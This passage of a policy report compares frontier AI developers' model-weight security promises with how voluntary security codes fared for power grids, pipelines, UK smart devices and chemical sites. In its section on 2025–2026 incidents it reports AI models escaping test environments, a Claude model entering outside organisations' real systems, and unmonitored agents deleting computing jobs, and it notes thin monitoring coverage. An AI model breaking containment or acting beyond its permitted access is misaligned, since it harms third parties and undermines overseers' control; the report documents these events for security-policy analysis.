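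The companies averaged 53 per cent overall but only 17 per cent on weight security, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on it. (The paper's results section gives the weight-security average as 22.9 per cent, which doesn't match the individual companies' scores.) The three weight-security indicators were cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could reach the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of them, and only Anthropic documented an insider-threat programme.

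A company that scored zero may still have had strong security, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and a careful company may keep its defences secret. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, and Meta released the weights of its main models to the public. But each indicator was met by at least one company, so some disclosure was evidently possible. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, and more than a year later the public could not tell whether most signatories had done anything new to protect their weights.

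At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists frameworks from 12 companies and identifies the security of model weights as a common element. France's Mistral and China's Z.ai both made this promise in Seoul, but two years later neither had published a full framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

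### What the companies' own frameworks promise

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in 2023 and gives the most detail about its security. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, first activated in May 2025. For the industry, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading state attackers, for models that could replace scarce experts in creating new biological weapons or automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic won't commit to that level itself unless it is confident that other relevant developers will do the same.

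This was a retreat, because until February 2026 the company had presented the stronger standard as its own commitment, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It also dropped an implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. However, the old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors were not taking similar precautions, and Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. Williams and Freund also accept the company's argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would have triggered expensive measures. They prefer an honest, weaker promise to one the company would not keep, but worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

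The gap between ASL-3 and SL4 is large. In its February risk report, Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access to weights, and software that blocks unapproved programs on staff computers. It excludes three kinds of attacker: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The company defines the last group broadly, as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, and these are the employees best placed to steal a model.

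That exclusion also makes it harder to accept the claim in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that frontier companies' security is broadly equivalent to SL3, because RAND meant SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates. ControlAI's 2025 paper said that no company had reached SL3. Companies may have improved since then, or one paper may simply apply the scale more strictly than the other.

Other developers' promises are harder to compare:

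| Developer | What it has said about securing its models | Future of Life Institute's grade for its safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Maintains ASL-3; recommends about SL4 for the whole industry at higher capabilities | B- |
| OpenAI | Added isolated testing, stronger encryption of weights and more monitoring as its models improved | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Its 2025 framework recommended levels from about SL2 to SL4, rising with capability | C |
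| xAI | Said in 2025 that it could stop a motivated attacker who did not work for a state from stealing critical model information | D |

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, based its grades on the opinions of seven outside experts, who reviewed public evidence and answers from the companies that returned its survey. None of its 37 indicators deals specifically with the theft of model weights, so a good grade is weak evidence of good security. More relevantly, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous threshold. Several made their pledges depend on what competitors did. A race between developers would produce this pattern, and Anthropic gives such a race as the reason for its own change.

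Anthropic's public roadmap shows that security able to withstand state attackers is still far off. In May, the company postponed a project to test extreme security, planned for that month, to September so that its engineers could work on more ordinary improvements first. It also doubted that isolated networks, which RAND's SL5 requires, would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under such conditions but had done little on the matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, and it aims to complete a broad upgrade of its defences by July 2027. These goals are not binding, and the company itself judges whether it has met them.

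### Breaches and failures in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to its models. The key gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, which the company had considered too dangerous for general release, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's second risk report. Anthropic responded quickly, cutting off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and found that the intruders had not reached the weights. But the incident shows that a company can guard its own network well and still lose control of access through a supplier.

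The same document described a longer failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models worked without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The gap covered 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and about 50,000 people whom only the contracting firms had vetted. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse. Such filters were part of the ASL-3 protections, the company's central promise for this kind of risk, yet for eleven months it did not notice that a large group of users lacked the filters.

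Several developers also failed to contain their own models. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered other organisations' real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic blamed a misconfigured environment at an outside testing firm (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The first case dated from April, and members of Congress complained in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar that it had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic seems to have discovered the problem because of a competitor's disclosure rather than through its own monitoring. It then paused some training and tightened its security, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach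 Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

These incidents were accidental, but a thief could exploit similar gaps in monitoring. As of August, Anthropic's automated monitors checked only 0.2 per cent of one category of internal traffic, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* places all the cyber incidents in that category. In another case, an employee's AI agents deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and staff noticed only because the jobs had disappeared.

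Insiders have stolen secrets from an AI company. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He took designs and software rather than a trained model. None of the incidents described here involved a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Companies may be protecting the weights well, or thefts may have gone undetected.

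Copying a model by training on its answers is easier than stealing its weights, and companies have reported large-scale copying of this kind. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these developers and has an interest in tighter controls on Chinese companies. It has since begun to hide or shorten the reasoning that its Fable 5 model shows, which makes the answers less useful for training a copy. In Anthropic's tests, this clearly reduced what a copycat model gained in coding and hacking but had mixed results in biology, and the company described the defences as "not yet highly robust". Blocking this kind of copying may also make stealing the weights more attractive.

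Ordinary misuse has continued despite the safeguards. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. A later report by Anthropic (2026) covers cases up to August 2026 and concludes that the danger comes more from attackers working faster and more broadly at every stage of an intrusion than from new ways to exploit software. Anthropic found and published these cases itself, so they are evidence both of active monitoring and of failed safeguards.

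Most of this record concerns Anthropic, partly because the company discloses so much. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was grateful that it had revealed alarming failures it did not have to disclose. A developer that published nothing would look safer, so the incidents can't show which company has the best security. They do show that one of the more safety-minded developers missed serious faults for months.

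### What companies did without being forced

Developers have protected their models for their own reasons. Theft of a model could destroy an advantage that took years to build, and business customers may avoid a supplier that cannot protect its systems. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. OpenAI said it deployed additional security controls that June, as its models approached its "High" threshold for biological risk. Both acted before the EU's security duty took effect in August 2025 and before California's law existed. But they knew the EU duty was coming, so the dates don't show how much of this work was voluntary and how much was preparation for the law.

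More recently, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's access to networks and tools and strengthened the encryption of its weights while the model was still in development, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It did this before deciding whether the model met its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In September it concluded that Astra met the threshold and released it with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A good voluntary framework should produce this kind of caution before the evidence is complete. But OpenAI also set the threshold, judged whether Astra met it and decided that its protections were sufficient for release.

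Companies have cooperated on security too. The Frontier Model Forum told a congressional subcommittee that its system for sharing threat information was in place and that it had allocated more than $10 million in funding. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if they work better and cost about the same. That could raise standards, but the cost condition limits it to improvements companies can afford anyway.

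## What happened when voluntary security codes became law

The oldest of the frontier AI companies' safety frameworks dates from 2023, so there is little evidence of how well companies keep such promises over time. Power companies, pipeline operators and makers of household devices have a longer record. Each industry had a voluntary code for years and then a law on much the same subject, which allows a rough comparison of how companies behaved under the code and under the law.

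### The power grid

In November 1965 a blackout left about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without power. The power companies responded by founding a council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write rules for keeping the grid stable. NERC couldn't fine a company that ignored them. By the late 1990s utilities were competing with each other and had less reason to cooperate, so NERC asked Congress for enforceable rules. The bills to create them stalled.

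On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people lost power. The blackout began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the path of its high-voltage lines and a software fault had disabled the alarms in its control room. A US-Canadian task force found that the company had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules. It also found that overgrown trees and poor training had contributed to earlier blackouts, so the industry already knew about these problems. The task force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties, and Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

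NERC still drafts the rules, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them and can order NERC to fill a gap. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The first mandatory rules took effect in June 2007, and in January 2008 FERC approved eight "critical infrastructure protection" standards, which deal mainly with cybersecurity.

Those standards protected only "critical" equipment, and at first each company decided for itself what was critical. NERC reported in 2009 that only 31 per cent of the companies answering a survey had identified even one critical asset. The figure was 29 per cent among owners and operators of power plants. Many of the companies that identified none may still have been following the rule as written. FERC later approved fixed criteria, which applied from 2016.

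The new criteria left gaps too. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that FERC had not ensured that the mandatory standards fully covered NIST's cybersecurity framework, the leading federal guidance. GAO's *Preparing for Evolving Cybersecurity Threats Facing the U.S. Electric Grid* (2019) also found that the size threshold above which power plants must meet all the standards rested on an incomplete analysis, because nobody had considered a coordinated attack on smaller sites in different places. Federal Times' *Is there a plan to protect the electric grid from cyberattacks?* (2019) puts the threshold at 1,500 megawatts. Ten plants of 1,400 megawatts each would not have to meet all the standards, although together they could supply more than New York City's summer peak demand. A compute threshold for AI could leave a similar gap, because it would apply to each model separately.

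FERC agreed with GAO's recommendations, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*. But it took FERC six years, until September 2025, to propose approving a stricter standard aimed at coordinated attacks on smaller sites.

The fines have sometimes been large. In 2019 one utility, which NERC did not name, agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards. The average of about $79,000 per violation was far below the maximum fine for a single day. Regulators did enforce the standards, but the company had still broken them more than a decade after they became mandatory.

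It is harder to say how much the law improved security. There seems to be no comparable survey of utilities' cybersecurity from the voluntary years, and the 2003 blackout was an accident, not an attack. The history is good evidence that voluntary rules had failed to keep trees away from power lines, but much weaker evidence about how well mandatory rules keep out hackers.

### Pipelines

Gas-fired power plants depend on pipelines, which had no mandatory federal cybersecurity rules until 2021. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversaw pipeline security through voluntary guidelines. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* had raised the question of whether industries that supply the grid, such as fuel transport, also needed mandatory standards.

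The guidelines had the same weakness as the early grid standards. GAO reported in December 2018 that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 most critical pipeline systems had told TSA that they had no critical facilities. TSA was also badly short of staff, and in 2014 its pipeline security branch had only one person.

On 7 May 2021 criminals used ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, against Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the East Coast. They got in through an old remote-access account that had no multifactor login, a safeguard that RAND's benchmark for AI developers includes at SL1, its lowest level. The attack hit the company's business network, but Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers queued for petrol in several states. Members of Congress complained afterwards that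 Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA security review. The company blamed the delay on the pandemic and an office move.

TSA issued its first binding order within three weeks of the Colonial attack. It required operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and name a security coordinator. A second order, on 19 July, required specific safeguards. The maximum fine was about $12,000 per violation per day, so fines for a single violation would have taken about a year to equal Colonial's ransom.

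Operators soon told TSA that many of the second order's requirements were unworkable on their systems, according to Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results-based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022). Restarting an office laptop after a software update causes little disruption, but restarting a computer that controls pumps may stop the flow of fuel. TSA loosened some requirements in December 2021 and replaced the order in July 2022 with one that specifies the results operators must achieve instead of the methods they must use.

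The speed of the original order probably contributed to its faults. TSA used an emergency power, quoted in its *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E*, that lets it issue a directive without giving notice or inviting comments. TSA could therefore act about ten weeks after the attack, but operators had no formal opportunity to point out what wouldn't work. TSA (2022) said it wrote the replacement with extensive input from industry.

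The 2022 order requires, among other results, that a pipeline can keep running safely if intruders get into the company's business network, which addresses what had gone wrong at Colonial. Each operator chooses its own methods and describes them in a plan that TSA must approve. Operators also need an incident response plan and a programme for testing their defences every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022).

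TSA's staff then had to judge each plan. In 2023 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported that TSA needed to better track and follow up on compliance. TSA has renewed the order repeatedly and proposed a permanent regulation in November 2024. Neither TSA nor the industry appears to have published figures on how many operators met the guidelines before the attack or achieve the required results now. The pipeline case is therefore useful evidence about how to write a rule, but not about whether the rule made pipelines more secure.

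### Household devices in Britain

Much better data exists on Britain's rules for smart doorbells, baby monitors and other connected products. In 2018 the government published a voluntary code of 13 guidelines for manufacturers, based on good practice at the time. The guidelines included not using default passwords, giving people a way to report security flaws, and keeping software up to date. The code became the basis of a European technical specification in 2019 and a full European standard in 2020, according to DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024).

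The consultancy Copper Horse has checked every year since 2018 whether manufacturers of popular devices offer a public way to report flaws. This is one of the cheapest measures in the code, and outsiders can easily check it. Only 9.7 per cent of manufacturers offered a way to report flaws in 2018, and 27.1 per cent did in 2022, four years after the code appeared.

The UK government considered a labelling scheme, rejected it and concluded that even the most basic security measures needed a law, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The UK PSTI Act Comes into Effect*. No single disaster prompted the change. Many manufacturers that responded to the government's consultations said they would rather be regulated than compete on security. That preference makes sense if customers can't tell a secure doorbell from an insecure one, because a company that spends more on security then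 gains few sales.

Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its security requirements took effect on 29 April 2024. They cover only three subjects from the code. A manufacturer may not use universal or easily guessed passwords. It must publish a contact for reporting flaws and say when people who report them can expect a reply. It must also state the minimum period for which it will supply security updates, but the law doesn't set its length. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, plus £20,000 a day for a continuing breach.

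Just before the law took effect, a survey for DSIT found that 58 per cent of the manufacturers that responded already had a contact for all their products. Only 33 of the 394 companies on the researchers' list took part, and some refused because they feared the consequences of admitting they didn't comply. When the researchers checked 70 companies' public information, they found evidence of a contact for only about a third. This difference is a good reason to distrust surveys in which companies report their own compliance.

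Compliance was poor at first. The consumer group Which? checked 128 brands shortly after the law took effect and judged in *How long will your smart tech last?* that 59 per cent had published a clear, compliant update period. It found no policy for 23 per cent. In DSIT's earlier survey, only 27 per cent of manufacturers said they published update periods for all their products. The rise from 27 to 59 per cent may be partly real, but Which? looked at different companies and counted differently.

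Online marketplaces did far worse. In the first two days, Which? looked at 282 listings for wireless cameras and smart doorbells on Amazon, eBay and Temu and judged 88 per cent non-compliant, according to *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech*. Many of the products had no brand, so there was no manufacturer's website on which to publish a policy. The act places duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors, and shops that buy and resell devices must check that they comply. The government had rejected a proposal to include marketplaces, so a site that only hosts another seller's listing does not have to check.

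Compliance has improved since then. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) found that the share of manufacturers worldwide that both accepted reports of flaws and gave response times, as the British law requires, rose from 9.4 per cent in 2023 to 21.2 per cent in 2024. The 2025 edition (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) found that it had risen to 27.7 per cent.

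The law made no visible difference, however, to the share with any reporting policy, with or without response times. That share rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2022. At that pace it would have reached 40.2 per cent in 2025, and the actual figure was 40.5 per cent. Panesar and colleagues were concerned that adoption had not accelerated.

The two results are compatible because the law seems to have led companies that already had a policy to add the detail it required, but to have had less effect on companies without one. Among companies with a policy, the share that gave response times rose from 39 per cent in 2023 to 68 per cent in 2025. Of the 68 manufacturers that Copper Horse added to its list in 2025, only 16 had a policy.

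Copper Horse also checks the manufacturers of popular devices at large retailers, which allows a comparison with places that had no such law:

| Retailers in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 56% | 73% | 86% |
| European Union | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| United States | 38% | 45% | 78% |

The figures show the share of manufacturers with a policy for reporting flaws. The text of the 2025 report swaps the European and American totals, so the last column follows its table of individual shops. In the year the law took effect, the British share rose by 17 percentage points, compared with about 5 in the EU and 7 in the United States. This larger rise is the best evidence that the law worked. By 2025, all the manufacturers the researchers checked at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy.

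The American share rose by more than 30 percentage points the following year without a comparable federal law, which weakens the comparison. Part of the increase probably comes from a change in method. In 2025 the researchers checked at most 15 manufacturers per shop, whereas in 2024 they had checked 29 at Walmart alone. A shorter list of bestsellers leaves out many obscure brands. The British law may also have improved American products, since a company that writes a policy for Britain can use it everywhere.

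A published policy doesn't guarantee that anybody reads the reports. Panesar and colleagues found that the exercise company Peloton had answered only 11 per cent of reports within the times recommended by the platform that handles them. The household brand Tefal printed a link to its policy in its manuals, but the link led to an error page. Some newer policies are in the legal section of a website, where a security researcher might not look. This suggests that the companies wrote them mainly to comply with the law.

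Enforcement has been gentle. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces the act, assessed more than 100 products and checked more than 200 manufacturers' policies in 2025/26. When it found violations, it helped companies correct them. Its published list of formal enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 covers building products, toys and foaming soap, but includes no action on a connected device under the security law. Nearly two years after the law took effect, OPSS had still not used its power to impose large fines. In August 2026 the government was asking businesses for their views as part of an interim review of the law, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

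### What these comparisons cannot prove

An event that leads to a law also changes behaviour by itself. The attack on Colonial gave pipeline operators reason to check their remote-access accounts whether or not TSA required it, and insurers and company boards were asking about ransomware at the same time. Any improvement in pipeline security after 2021 could therefore have come from TSA's order, the reaction to the attack, or both.

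Comparing figures from before and after a law takes effect is also a poor way to judge it. British manufacturers knew for several years that the device law was coming, and some probably acted early. Their changes appear in the figures for the voluntary period, which makes the code look more successful and the law less so. When a new law requires companies to report incidents, the number of known attacks may rise even if security is improving.

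Changing which companies are measured can hide or exaggerate a trend. When Copper Horse widened its list from 332 manufacturers to 446 in 2023, the share with a policy fell from 27.1 to 24.0 per cent, although the number with one rose from 90 to 107. The added companies may also have made the law's later effect look smaller than it was. Following the same companies throughout would avoid this problem but miss new companies, which often have the weakest security.

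Most of the figures also measure paperwork or visible practices rather than security. A contact address, an approved plan and a list of critical equipment may help, but none shows how many intrusions a company prevented. A better test would compare successful attacks on similar companies with and without the law. Such data are rare because victims often keep attacks secret and may not notice them.

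A more serious problem is that all three cases are codes that became law. Governments seldom replace a voluntary code that works, so such cases will mostly be failures. They can show that voluntary security sometimes fails for years in important industries, but not how often, because they leave out the codes that worked well enough that legislators didn't act.

### The AI code at the same stage

Britain published a voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025, and it has developed much as the device code did. Like that code, it has 13 main points. It covers AI systems, including generative AI, from design and development through deployment and maintenance to end of life, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes new AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide* (2025). Under the code, organisations should identify and protect their models and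 data, secure their infrastructure and suppliers, and test systems before use. UKAuthority's *DSIT publishes code of practice for cyber security of AI* also lists regular security updates, monitoring of system behaviour, and proper disposal of data and models.

The code sets a baseline for ordinary organisations as well as AI developers. It doesn't require a developer to reach a particular RAND security level or withstand attacks by a foreign intelligence service. A hospital that builds a chatbot on someone else's model could follow the code, but a frontier developer would need to do much more to protect its model weights.

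The government planned from the start to turn the code into an international standard through ETSI, the European standards body that had done the same for connected devices. ETSI released the resulting European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025, and the British code will change to match it, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). Turning the code into a European standard took 11 months, compared with more than two years for devices. Like the code, the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

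The next step took much longer for devices, a little over six years from the code to its first binding requirements. On the same timetable, the AI code would become binding in early 2031. A delay that was tolerable for doorbells would span many generations of AI models, because companies replace doorbell models every few years and frontier AI models every few months.

Legislators might also choose the wrong parts of the code. The device law took three requirements, all fairly simple and mostly visible from outside. The nearest equivalents for AI would be a contact for reporting flaws and a statement of how long a system will get security updates. Both would be useful, but neither would stop an employee from copying the weights. Measures that would stop this, such as limits on access and outgoing data, are mostly invisible to outsiders, so a researcher couldn't survey them by reading company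 websites.

The British law has had the most success with well-known brands in large shops and the least with nameless sellers on marketplaces. The few frontier developers are more like the well-known brands, but a regulator would face the same problem with open-weight models as with marketplace sellers, because anyone can copy the models, rename them and offer them for download.

If a serious theft of model weights happened before Parliament acted, ministers would be under pressure to impose rules within weeks, as TSA was in 2021. They could start from the ETSI standard, which industry had already seen and commented on, and this should help them avoid unworkable requirements. But they would still have to add protection against state attackers, which a baseline standard leaves out.

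## Security rules for dangerous chemicals and pathogens

The danger with chemicals and pathogens is that someone will take a useful material and turn it into a weapon. Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, and laboratories grow anthrax bacteria to develop vaccines. This danger is closer to the misuse of AI than the threat to pipelines and doorbells, which attackers want to disable or break into. Rules for pipelines and household devices went from voluntary to binding, but the American chemical rules went the other way when a binding law lapsed in 2023 and left only voluntary measures.

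### How the chemical standards worked

Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2006 to write security rules for high-risk chemical sites. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) began the next year, and CISA later took over running them. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* describe the main steps:

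1. A site compared its stock with a list of more than 300 "chemicals of interest", most of which had a threshold quantity. The list covered chemicals that could harm the neighbours if released, that thieves could turn into weapons, or that saboteurs could misuse.
2. A site above a threshold reported its holdings to DHS.
3. DHS picked out the high-risk sites, which assessed their own weaknesses, and placed each in one of four tiers.
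4. Each high-risk site wrote a plan for meeting 18 performance standards, on subjects such as fences, access control, staff vetting and cybersecurity.
5. DHS reviewed the plan and, once it had approved it, inspected the site to see whether the owner was following it. It could order the owner to correct any failings.

The standards were outcome-based because, as an official explained on a GAO podcast, security measures that suit an oil refinery in Texas may not be feasible for a corner store in rural Iowa.

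By February 2018 DHS had screened 29,195 facilities and judged 3,500 of them high-risk, according to GAO, so inspectors could skip about seven out of eight. The tiers let DHS start with the most dangerous sites. It began checking staff at those sites against the terrorist watchlist in December 2015 and extended the checks to the lower tiers in July 2019. An AI regulator with few inspectors could also start with the highest-risk developers, but this is harder under a law like California's that puts every large developer in one class.

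A quantity threshold also gives companies a reason to keep less of a dangerous chemical. DHS counted more than 3,000 sites that removed or reduced their holdings. A compute threshold, the equivalent for AI, becomes outdated faster. A given amount of a chemical stays equally dangerous, but a given amount of compute can produce more capable models as algorithms improve.

DHS relied on owners to report their stock honestly and correctly. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot exploded in the town of West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The owner had never reported the depot's ammonium nitrate to DHS, so DHS hadn't screened the site. Other owners reported but made mistakes. Anderson (2019), a GAO official, told a Senate committee that more than 2,700 facilities had probably misreported how far a toxic cloud from their site could travel, a figure DHS used to judge their risk. A developer's estimate of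 its own training computation would need checking for the same reason.

### Slow approvals and old guidance

Reviewing the plans took far longer than writing the rules. In April 2013, six years after the programme began, GAO estimated that clearing the backlog would take another seven to nine years. DHS then made its reviews more efficient. By July 2015 about 900 plans remained, which GAO expected to take another 9 to 12 months. DHS later cleared them all. A regulator of frontier AI would have a handful of plans to review instead of thousands, though each would be harder to judge.

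DHS didn't begin checking whether sites were following their approved plans until September 2013. GAO found that 34 of the 69 sites DHS had inspected by February 2015 had missed the deadline for at least one promised measure, and that DHS had no documented procedure for dealing with such sites. Inspections later sped up, and inspectors had made more than 3,500 compliance visits by May 2018.

In May 2020 GAO found that DHS hadn't updated the cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years and had no routine process for reviewing it. The 18 standards could have accommodated new defences because they didn't name particular products. But owners and inspectors used the guidance to decide what was good enough, so an outcome-based rule can become outdated if its supporting documents aren't updated.

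CISA told Congress that the programme had improved security at the sites by around 60 per cent, according to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*. But CISA was assessing its own programme, and in 2018 GAO found that DHS wasn't evaluating how much its compliance inspections reduced vulnerability. There is better evidence that inspectors found real problems. About a third of site visits revealed security gaps, which according to CISA officials included unmonitored alarm systems and missing background checks.

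The clearest numbers come from the staff checks, in which DHS vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist. The vetting cost CISA about $500,000 a year for about eight years. That is roughly $4 million in total, or about $8 a person and $300,000 a match. A match doesn't show that the vetting prevented an attack, but chemical companies couldn't have made these checks themselves, because only the government may search the list.

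### How the law lapsed

The programme would expire unless Congress periodically renewed it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired on 28 July. Paul later also held up the renewal of the law on sharing cyber-threat information.

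Paul argued that the rules burdened business, kept small companies out of the industry and duplicated other federal programmes. The last point had some basis, since GAO had found overlapping requirements in six of the eight federal chemical security programmes it compared with CFATS in 2021. But GAO had also found possible gaps, because the law exempted some kinds of facility. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that both large and small chemical companies had pushed through their associations for the rules to be renewed.

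Paul predicted that "nobody will notice," since owners wouldn't tear down fences they had already built. That was plausible, but a fence protects less if the owner stops paying people to watch it. A security director at the large distributor Brenntag, quoted by Quartz, said the company would keep its existing plans but worried that companies under financial pressure might not. Four months after the lapse, a CISA official estimated that hundreds of security gaps had gone unidentified, assuming that cancelled inspections would have found problems as often as earlier ones had.

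Nobody seems to have measured what owners did after the programme lapsed. The chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee had asked GAO to study what ending it would do, and when it lapsed he said, "I guess we'll find out this way." Three years later, CISA still hadn't assessed the effects and no longer kept the old inspection data in a form GAO could use. GAO interviewed six companies and three industry associations, and all nine said that losing the watchlist checks was their most serious problem.

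The voluntary replacement, CISA's ChemLock programme, then shrank too. It offers free advice, training and site assessments, but the staff supporting chemical security fell from 214 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, and CISA stopped most of the on-site assessments. Company representatives told GAO that when CISA was still their regulator, they had discussed weaknesses candidly with their contacts there, without fear of sanctions. This is evidence against the claim that companies open up only to a partner that cannot punish them.

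GAO recommended in September 2026 that CISA offer voluntary watchlist checks. DHS refused, citing legal and privacy problems and the resources it would need. Congress had not restored the standards by the time of GAO's report, and industry groups have continued to ask it to. Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Advocates Converge on Capitol Hill for Security, Tax Reform* describes one such campaign by distributors.

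An expiry date is attractive in an AI law because it makes legislators revisit rules that may have become outdated. The expiry date in the chemical security law also let one senator end a programme that almost the whole House supported. Congress could avoid this by setting a date for a compulsory review and keeping the rules in force until it votes to change them.

### The industry's own programme

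American chemical companies had a voluntary programme long before CFATS. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, ten principles and six codes on subjects such as pollution, accidents and worker safety. Every member had to adopt it, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

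King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They took the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit. They compared each plant's actual emissions with this estimate to see whether it was dirty for its kind, and tracked the yearly change in the difference to see whether it was improving relative to its competitors.

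Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but this difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggested that companies could use membership to hide poor performance, since outsiders couldn't easily tell committed members from those that had joined to improve their reputation. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme would have looked very successful to anyone who studied only its members.

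Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later found worse results in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Their study followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for companies' choice to join.

By October 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members needed third-party certification. However, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party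 certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents either.

These studies measured pollution and accidents, so they don't show whether Responsible Care kept out thieves or terrorists. They are still a warning about the September accord between Trump and six AI companies, which provides for auditors but no clear penalties. King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that successful programmes combine impartial checks with outside pressure, such as a credible threat of regulation. Responsible Care added impartial checks, but they don't seem to have been enough by themselves.

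### Listed pathogens

Pathogens have stricter rules than chemicals. In 1995 an Ohio man with links to white supremacists obtained plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection. Congress responded the next year by regulating shipments of the most dangerous organisms. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possesses these organisms.

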